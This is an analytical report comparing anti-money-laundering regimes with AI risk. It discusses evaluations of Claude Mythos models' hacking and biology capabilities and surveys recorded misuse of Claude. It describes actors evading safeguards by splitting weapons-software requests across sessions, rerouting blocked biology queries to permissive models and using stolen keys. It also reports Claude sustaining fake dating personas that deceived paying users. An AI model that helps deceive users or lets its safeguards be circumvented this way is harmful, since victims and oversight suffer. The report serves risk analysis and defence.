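If a drug dealer bought a house with a suitcase full of banknotes, it would make people ask where the money came from. Money laundering means making such money look legitimate, and investigators usually describe three stages. The dealer first gets the cash into the financial system, perhaps by mixing it with a restaurant's takings. Transfers between companies and countries then hide its origin. Finally, the dealer gets the money back in a form that looks legitimate, such as a loan or the rent from a building.

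Corrupt officials, people smugglers and ransomware gangs generally need to launder their proceeds. Laundering is unnecessary for crimes that make no money, such as most murders, and for small thefts whose proceeds are spent directly on food or rent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals made about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6% of the world economy, and that about $1.6 trillion of it was available for laundering.

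Banking is a weaker counterexample than the internet in one respect, because no single advance in banking visibly raised fraud, drug dealing and corruption together. But all of these crimes use the banking system, and a few thousand licensed companies control much of the access to it.

### From drug money to most serious crime

The United States had required banks to report large cash transactions since 1970, but the international rules against money laundering grew out of the war on drugs. A 1988 UN convention required countries to make laundering drug money a crime. The next year the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common standards, and in April 1990 it issued 40 recommendations. They centred on drug money, partly because governments agreed more readily about drugs than about tax or corruption.

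A bank's main duties have changed little since then.

1. It must establish who a customer is and, for a company, who really owns it.
2. It must watch for transactions that do not fit what it knows of the customer, such as a student who receives $200,000 from six countries.
3. It must report suspicions to a national financial intelligence unit and must not tell the customer.
4. It must keep records so that investigators can follow the money later.

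The list of crimes grew much more than the list of duties. FATF extended its standards from drug money to other serious crimes in 1996, and to the financing of terrorism in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. In 2003 it named 20 categories of crime that every country should cover, including fraud, bribery, human trafficking, environmental crime and murder. It also applied its standards to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants, because launderers had turned to them as banks grew stricter. It added tax crimes in 2012 and extended the standards to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2018 and 2019.

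So the change from one harm to many took about 13 years. It was fairly easy because a bank clerk does not need to know which crime produced the money. The same odd pattern of deposits may come from cocaine or stolen pensions, and the police can work out which.

FATF sends teams to assess each country's system and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks may treat customers from a listed country with more suspicion, so governments work hard to get off the list. FATF cannot fine anybody, but national regulators punish the banks themselves. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of Canada's largest banks, pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Over six years it had left about $18 trillion of transactions without automatic monitoring, and several laundering networks had used its branches.

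### What the controls catch and what they cost

Governments seize very little criminal money. The UN study of 2011 found that they seized or froze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of what criminals laundered through the financial system. Europol found that authorities in the EU froze about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances was below 0.1%, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times what governments recovered.

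All three figures compare a sum officials can count with one they have to guess. The guess may far exceed what banks could catch. A street dealer hands most of the takings to a supplier and spends much of the rest, so only part of the money ever needs laundering. Some estimates may also count the same banknotes at several levels of the trade.

Confiscation is also only one aim of anti-money-laundering policy. Bank records help to convict people whose money has already gone, and the difficulty of using the profits may deter some crimes. The American economists Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman suggested in 2004 that launderers' fees could indicate this deterrent effect, since criminals would have to pay more if banks were hard to get past. But researchers have only scattered examples of fees from court cases. Michael Levi, Reuter and Terence Halliday concluded in 2018 that the data were too poor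 to tell whether the system worked. This makes Pol's precise percentage hard to defend, but it also means that the policy had not been shown to work after almost thirty years.

The costs are equally uncertain. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated in 2023 that financial institions spend $206 billion a year worldwide on fighting financial crime. The company extrapolated from a survey of bank staff and included work such as checking customers against sanctions lists. The GAO, which has no commercial interest in the result, examined the accounts of 11 American banks in 2020 and found a lighter burden. Compliance with the main money-laundering law took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample is too small to give a national total.

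Neither estimate covers the harm to customers whom banks turn away. Closing an account may be cheaper for a bank than investigating it. In 2013 Barclays decided to stop serving many money-transfer companies, including one that Somali families in Britain relied on to support relatives.

### Much evidence from one place

Financial reports help with a wider range of cases than evidence from drug squads or airport scanners does. American institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. In the previous year, according to the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, reports from banks and other businesses were linked to more than a third of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime, more than a quarter of those into public corruption and about a fifth of those into international terrorism. A link does not mean that the report solved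 the case.

However, Europol found in 2017 that EU authorities investigated only about 10% of these reports further. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a criminal and almost nothing if it reports an innocent customer, so it has an incentive to over-report.

Platforms similarly supply evidence, and a change in the law can cut it off. In December 2020, European privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which left some companies without a clear legal basis for scanning messages for child abuse images. NCMEC's reports linked to the EU fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption restored the scanning, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse almost certainly did not fall nearly that much, so the police were no longer learning about much of it. The exemption expired on April 3, 2026.

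Criminals can also go around a shared checkpoint. Exchanges in most large economies must now check their customers, but a fraudster can move coins between digital wallets that no company controls and cash out where the checks are weak. People who reported cryptocurrency fraud to the FBI in 2025 had lost more than $11 billion, 22% more than a year earlier, according to ASIS International.

When one regulator handles many harms, they still compete for specialists and attention, as the argument about AI assumes, but they do so inside one organisation. Ofcom has to decide whether its next investigator works on terrorism, suicide forums or child abuse, much as a government decides between ministries. A single regulator can see all the demands at once and transfer staff quickly, but if it is weak or badly funded, it leaves every kind of victim exposed.

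### A network, a bank and a model

AI does more of the criminal's work than the internet or the banking system. The internet delivers a fraudster's message and a bank moves the payment, but until recently a person had to write the message and answer the victim's questions. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to take over such work, in spear phishing for example, so that more people could carry out attacks, at a higher rate and against a wider range of targets. AI could also help with tasks that people can otherwise only read about online, such as turning a software flaw into a working break-in.

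A company that runs a model on its own servers is in some ways better placed than a bank to prevent harm. It sees a request before any harm occurs, whereas laundering controls mostly find money after the crime. It can also refuse one answer without closing the account. But its evidence is often harder to interpret. A bank would find an unexplained $200,000 odd in almost any student's account, but it is normal for a biology student to ask a model how a virus spreads.

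Open-weight models remove the checkpoint that companies running banks and networks provide. Banks and networks are useful because they connect people. A launderer eventually wants money that shops accept, and a fraudster has to reach victims through somebody's platform or phone network, so both end up dealing with a company that a regulator can find. A person can run a downloaded model alone, with no provider watching, and get equally good advice. Cash is the closest equivalent in finance, but it is bulky and runs out, while a model can be copied for almost nothing.

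AI also leaves less time to build shared defences. The EU proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and issued its first fine under it five years later. FATF took 13 years to widen its rules from drug money to a long list of crimes. Those delays did harm, but they were tolerable because criminals took two decades to learn how the internet could help with each kind of crime. A developer can give millions of users a better model in one afternoon, and if the model is better at several dangerous tasks, users get all of those abilities at once.

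## Claude Mythos Preview: how far one AI advance raises several risks

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave access only to some organisations that maintain important software, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had tested the model on both hacking and biology and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model until then.

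These two fields are a good test of whether one advance in a general model raises the risk of several kinds of harm at once, because even a coarse classification would put them in separate domains.

### A leap in hacking

An attacker who has found a software flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. In Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost always failed to write exploits for them.

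The clearest comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview uses the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then fixed them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the old version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times.

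The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, and grades the worst crash they cause on a scale of one to five. At level five, the attacker fully controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, and nothing higher, from about 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. Fuzzers usually stop at the crash, so this result weakens the comparison between them and AI.

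Mythos Preview also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would have trouble exploiting it.

Outside evaluators agreed that Mythos Preview was a large advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the biggest improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. A later version completed both of AISI's simulated networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had solved before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

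All these tests measure what the model can do, which is not quite the same as uplift. The nearest evidence on uplift is an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Nobody compared them with similar engineers who had only a search engine and a fuzzer, though such a group would probably have made little progress overnight.

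### Where the hacking skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

If that is right, a company that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking. But the statement is limited evidence for the broader premise. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check how much of it concerned security. An exploit is also a kind of program, so improvements in coding could easily carry over to hacking. The statement does not cover biology, which has much less in common with coding.

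### A smaller step in biology

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, includes a trial in which biologists tried to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence, and each had 16 hours to work. Graders checked the instructions for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

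| Group | Participants | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six other people who had only the internet. That group used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so the trial measured the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary customer could get.

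These groups are small. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. A gap of that size can therefore arise without any improvement in the model. The group with Mythos Preview beat the Opus 4.6 group by more than twice that gap, but averaged only 1.3 fewer failures than the Opus 4.5 group.

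Nobody in any group wrote a complete set of instructions. The best attempt with Mythos Preview contained two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and the average with Mythos Preview was well above that. Reducing errors still matters, because an expert could correct two more easily than seven. But even with perfect instructions, someone would have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

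The next table sets other results in the two fields side by side.

| Field | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Hacking | Programs fully taken over in the OSS-Fuzz test | 0 | 10 |
| Hacking | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Biology | First long virology task | 79% | 81% |
| Biology | Second long virology task | 91% | 94% |
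| Biology | Virology questions with images | 48% | 57% |

The first two rows show a skill that went from almost absent to reliable. Biology saw no comparable change, partly because Opus 4.6 had left little room for improvement on the long virology tasks. On the questions with images, both models scored far above the experts, who averaged only 22%. Yet people using these models could not write a complete protocol.

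Experts who worked with Mythos Preview found it most useful for combining published research quickly. More than a dozen of them rated its help with planning a catastrophic attack on a scale from zero to four. The median was two, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a four. They complained that it proposed elaborate plans over simple ones and presented guesses as confidently as established facts. It also tended to build on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found the results no better than those from earlier models.

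Hacking may also have improved faster because a computer can check the result immediately. An exploit either takes over the program or doesn't, so a developer can train a model through thousands of attempts a day at similar coding problems. By contrast, checking a virology protocol requires an expert to read it or weeks of laboratory work.

### The thresholds Anthropic judged the model against

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

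Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, but applied the matching safeguards anyway, including filters that monitor conversations in real time. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, because the experts had found weaknesses in its reasoning and judgement. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research.

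Anthropic restricted the release mainly because of the hacking results, which showed the largest jump in a dangerous skill. The formal thresholds in its safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic chose caution on its own judgement, and a competitor with the same results could have chosen otherwise.

### Seven months later: Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic began releasing each new model of this class in two forms, starting with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is open to everyone but has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. This is a cross-sector defence because one company's filters cover both biological and cyber attacks, though each kind of attack still needs its own filter.

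Anthropic released its latest pair of models on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the model's scores with those of Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 76.3% | 38% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 89.6% | 52% |
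| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 85.1% | 29% |

Performance improved again in both fields, and again improved more in hacking. But protein design is ordinary drug research, so the last row is weak evidence about weapons. The general version of the model also improved in fields far from either danger. Its score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics test and from 65.6% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

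METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. Its evidence came mainly from a task about training a small language model faster and from information that Anthropic supplied. The finding fits the idea that AI skills improve fastest when results can be checked quickly and automatically, but METR didn't test that explanation.

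Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's results from an exercise in which specialist teams planned biological research. The model saved the teams more time than Claude Opus 5.5 had. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. But the plans still would not work, since no report has scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

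Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but was not convinced that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change. Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR, which published an independent review of the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, noted that it depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow and usually small, while Anthropic released three major models between September 1 and November 9. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated definition of the threshold, so the judgements of April and November did not use exactly the same standard.

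Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out between the two Mythos versions, covers a third kind of harm, covert influence campaigns. In a test of planning and running a simulated campaign, Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 in hacking and differed only modestly from it in biology. Two models from different product lines thus reached similar levels in all three fields, which suggests that the skills have something in common.

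### Do unrelated skills rise together?

One company's tests of its own models are a narrow base, so it helps to look at benchmark scores from many developers. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. Its measure, the Spearman rank correlation, is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

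1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models take a maths test and a coding test. The third-best at maths comes first in coding, which pushes the top two down one place each. The other two keep their places. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

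Much of this agreement may simply reflect progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so benchmarks that cover many years will agree for that reason alone. Similarly, newer phones have better cameras and better batteries than older ones, although separate teams design the two parts. Epoch AI warns about this effect and notes that some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. None of its categories is a harm domain, so the figure of 0.68 does not measure the link between hacking and virology.

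Timing still matters to the argument about sectors, though, because a bank and a public health agency face trouble in the same years whether one invention caused it or two separate lines of work happened to advance together. The cause matters more to anyone who wants to stop the trouble at its source.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a second method, principal component analysis. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would account for much more of the variation than the others.

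The first component explained about half of the variance in benchmark scores, and every benchmark, including tests of science, coding and maths, had a positive weight in it. Epoch AI treats it as a measure of general capability. A second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but poor at maths and at interpreting images. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

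This method may make the scores look more alike than they are, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks and Epoch AI filled each gap with the scores of the five most similar models. The first component also leaves half of the variance unexplained. Some of that is noise, but a model can still improve a lot at hacking and only a little at biology, as Mythos Preview did.

Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method to build its own index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. On this index, the company's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the earlier period ends. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the new model precisely. Still, the index supports the view that the April release was a broad advance that went beyond hacking.

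### One ability or many purchases

Epoch AI offers two explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for why scores on different tasks rise together. In the deep explanation, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the contingent explanation, the skills are separate and a developer has to pay to train each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies can afford to train all the skills.

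AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and this was how they overtook programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths without further investment. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if one general ability determined performance in every field. Epoch AI considers neither point strong, and benchmark scores would be roughly the same under either explanation.

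Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which Anthropic did not set out to produce, is better evidence for the deep explanation, at least for closely related skills. The slower progress in biology suggests that improvement in one skill helps less with skills that are less related to it, although the difficulty of checking biological work could also explain the slower progress.

The two explanations call for different controls. If a developer has to train each skill separately, it can avoid some dangers by leaving certain skills out, and a regulator could ask which ones it has trained. If the skills share one source, the developer cannot leave out the dangerous ones and has to rely on filters and restricted access. Even in the first case, the developer may have less choice in practice, because the dangerous skills are closely related to profitable ones. Software companies want models that find flaws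 and drug companies want models that design proteins, so a developer would probably still train both skills.

### Three domains on different clocks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares progress across domains using the institute's own tests of more than 30 models, the latest from October 2025.

| Domain | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 | Completed 50% in 2025, when a model also first finished an expert-level task |
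| Biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Passed the experts in 2024 and reached about 60% above them in 2025 |
| Software work | Under 5% success on hour-long tasks in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |

AISI also reports that models have become more persuasive. In biology, it measured uplift as well as exam scores. Non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, those odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group succeeded, not 47%. This effect is larger than Anthropic's trial might suggest, but AISI's graders could consider a protocol feasible even if it contained some of Anthropic's 18 critical failures. Neither trial tested whether the writers could carry out the work in a laboratory.

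AI progress in hacking has since sped up. AISI estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend. The test can no longer measure them well, because they succeeded so often on its longest tasks and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

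METR's results for ordinary software work imply a similar pace, with a doubling every 4.2 months. This supports Anthropic's account that hacking improved along with coding in general. AISI has not published a comparable doubling time for biology, where most of its results compare models with experts.

Models improved in all of these domains but reached important points at different times. They outperformed biologists on exam questions in 2024, completed their first expert-level hacking task in 2025 and became reliable at writing exploits in 2026. This counts against the strongest version of the premise, in which every danger increases sharply at the same time. But the gaps give sectors little relief, because governments took five to 15 years to build several of the defences against bombs and hijackings. Two threats that arrive a year or two apart would still overlap for most of the time it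 takes to prepare.

### Four defences with a shared cause

Correlated risks are a problem even when each defence is no weaker on average. Suppose a country has four defences, against hacking, fraud, biological attack and political deception, and each fails in 20% of years. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured real failure rates in this way.

If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly three defences fail in a given year is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8, or 2.56%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Three or more therefore fail in the same year about 2.7% of the time, or about once every 37 years.

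Now suppose that a single event, such as the release of a much more capable model, can weaken all the defences at once. This happens in one year out of four, and each defence then has a 65% chance of failing. In the other three years the chance is 5%, so the average is still 20%. Three or more defences fail together in 56.3% of the bad years and almost never in the others. Over all years, the figure is 14.1%, or about once in seven years.

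| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular defence fails in a year | 20% | 20% |
| Years with three or four failures | 2.7% | 14.1% |
| Years with no failure | 41% | 61% |
| Chance that a second defence fails in a year when the first does | 20% | 54% |

A national agency that can help only two sectors at a time is overwhelmed about five times as often in the second case as in the first. A regulator who looks at only one sector cannot detect the difference, because each defence fails equally often in both cases.

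A shared cause makes the danger harder to see because more years pass without any failure: 61%, compared with 41% if failures were independent. Independent failures would produce five years in a row without a failure only 1.2% of the time, so an official who assumed independence and saw such a run would reasonably conclude that the defences had improved. With a shared cause, such a run happens 8.8% of the time even though nothing has improved.

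The last row of the table shows that when failures share a cause, a wave of successful fraud means another defence is more than twice as likely to fail in the same year. This gives hospitals a reason to prepare, which they would not have if failures were independent, but they can do so only if somebody passes on the warning from the banks.

Defenders can also reduce several risks at once by addressing their shared cause. If testing models before release halved the number of bad years, to one in eight, three or more defences would fail together in 7.1% of years. A sector acting alone would have to make its own defence almost perfect to achieve the same reduction.

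## Recorded misuse of Claude across seven areas of harm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people have misused Claude, which tests of a model's abilities can't show. It covers operations that the company's investigators shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biology, fraud and the copying of AI models. The people involved used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved model copying, used the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

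### From stolen data to copied models

The hacking did the clearest damage. Anthropic attributes several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records.

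In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score employees' articles. The station broadcast the material daily, and local news outlets carried it. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them, the user cited anonymous sources instead.

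In Mali, a single Claude subscriber did the work of an engineering team by using Claude to build Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service. The system collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number does not require one. Anthropic closed the account, but the system still works because it runs at the customer's site with a local AI model.

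A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a missile with several versions, one of them hypersonic. Claude helped write and test the software that steers a vehicle in flight. The cell hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions, and Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. But the cell had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so it could keep using that software after its accounts were closed.

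In the fraud case, a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who paid to continue the conversations. The studio hired real people for video calls and mixed their profiles with the invented ones. Each exchange, as presented to Claude, looked like ordinary role play. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness. Anthropic does not estimate how much money the users lost.

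The largest copying campaign came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, is legitimate if the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, made through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and says the exchanges helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model.

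Unlike the other areas of harm, copying Claude directly harms only Anthropic's business. But it can contribute to the other harms by spreading Claude's abilities to more people without its safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a copied model could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. If that finding is right, it supports the view that a model's skills share one source. But Anthropic publishes no figures for it and has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

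### Five ambiguous cases in biology

The biology cases are all less clear than the Yemeni rocket case. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The first case began with a grant application for altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could help it spread and escape the immune system. Such research can help people design vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Claude's filters blocked the requests. The platform the researchers were using then added a feature that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers.

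A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

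The last two cases involve venoms and toxins. Both researchers described medical goals, such as new painkillers, but one told Claude to keep the identity of certain substances vague in progress reports to a national research programme. This looks suspicious, although the scientist might have been protecting an unpublished discovery. The filters hardly interfered in either case. Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and doesn't think a filter can reliably detect an expert's intentions.

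Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the biology cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want to use American models for sensitive work, but not that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

### Whose problem each case would be

The table counts the published cases in each area, treating each of the seven Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying as one case.

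| Area | Cases | Authorities that would normally respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | Police, cybersecurity agencies, data protection regulators |
| Influence campaigns | 9 | Election authorities, regulators of broadcasters and online platforms |
| Surveillance | 10 | Courts, data protection regulators |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Export control agencies, UN sanctions panels, intelligence services |
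| Biology | 5 | Biosafety regulators, research funders, health ministries |
| Fraud | 1 | Police, consumer protection agencies |
| Copying of models | 7 | Civil courts, trade authorities |

No single authority covers even half of these areas. A worse problem is that a state was the actor or the customer in many of the cases. Sector-specific defence relies on the responsible authority wanting to protect the victims, and in these cases it often did not. Malian judges are supposed to limit what the intelligence service can see, but the service got a system that bypasses those limits. Chinese police and Iranian security units used Claude to monitor dissidents. Anthropic also linked officials of the United Arab Emirates to a campaign that prepared testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

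### Actors who worked in several areas

Anthropic does not say how many actors worked in more than one area, but by a rough count based on its descriptions, the same actor or group clearly did so in 11 of the 44 cases.

Three of the 11 combined hacking with fraud. A French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. A Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into hotel booking and financial platforms also mass-produced verified accounts for later use. The same criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. The third was a group that sold customers what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, gave them a different model and stole their login details.

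Four others combined surveillance with influence campaigns. The operator behind Radio Lengo Songo, for instance, also kept files on opposition politicians. Three combined it with malware or phishing, and one Iranian account compiled data for targeting American warships while helping to build a domestic surveillance system. A looser definition of surveillance that included personal files on members of the European Parliament would add at least three more cases.

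Because the sample was hand-picked, the quarter of cases that crossed between areas doesn't show how common such crossing is, and there is no comparable count from before AI. Hackers sold stolen card numbers long before 2025, and secret services have always combined spying with propaganda. Most of the crossings were between neighbouring areas, and no actor combined biology with anything else. The cases therefore give little sign that AI is turning hackers into bioweapon makers, but the argument about sectors requires only that specialised attackers use the same model.

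The actors were more alike in how they reached Claude. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so many actors used resellers and networks of fake accounts, including the dating studio and the customer who wrote the smallpox-family application. Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two of the other companies accused of copying. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. This black market contributes to several kinds of harm, and closing it would hinder all of them, at least until the buyers switched to a model they could download.

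### How much weight the cases can bear

Anthropic states that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Only one case involves fraud, although fraud causes most of the losses that people report to the FBI, so the selection can be very misleading. The cases also don't include totals over time, so readers cannot tell from them whether misuse rose in several areas at once. They do show that people misused the same few models in all seven areas within nine months.

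Attempted misuse does not always cause harm, either. Researchers rate influence campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, where category one means a campaign stayed within a single community on one platform. Anthropic rated eight of the nine campaigns it recorded, placing one in category one, three in category two, three in category three, and only Radio Lengo Songo in category four. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, and hardly anyone responded. Russian state media reached real audiences, but through channels they already had.

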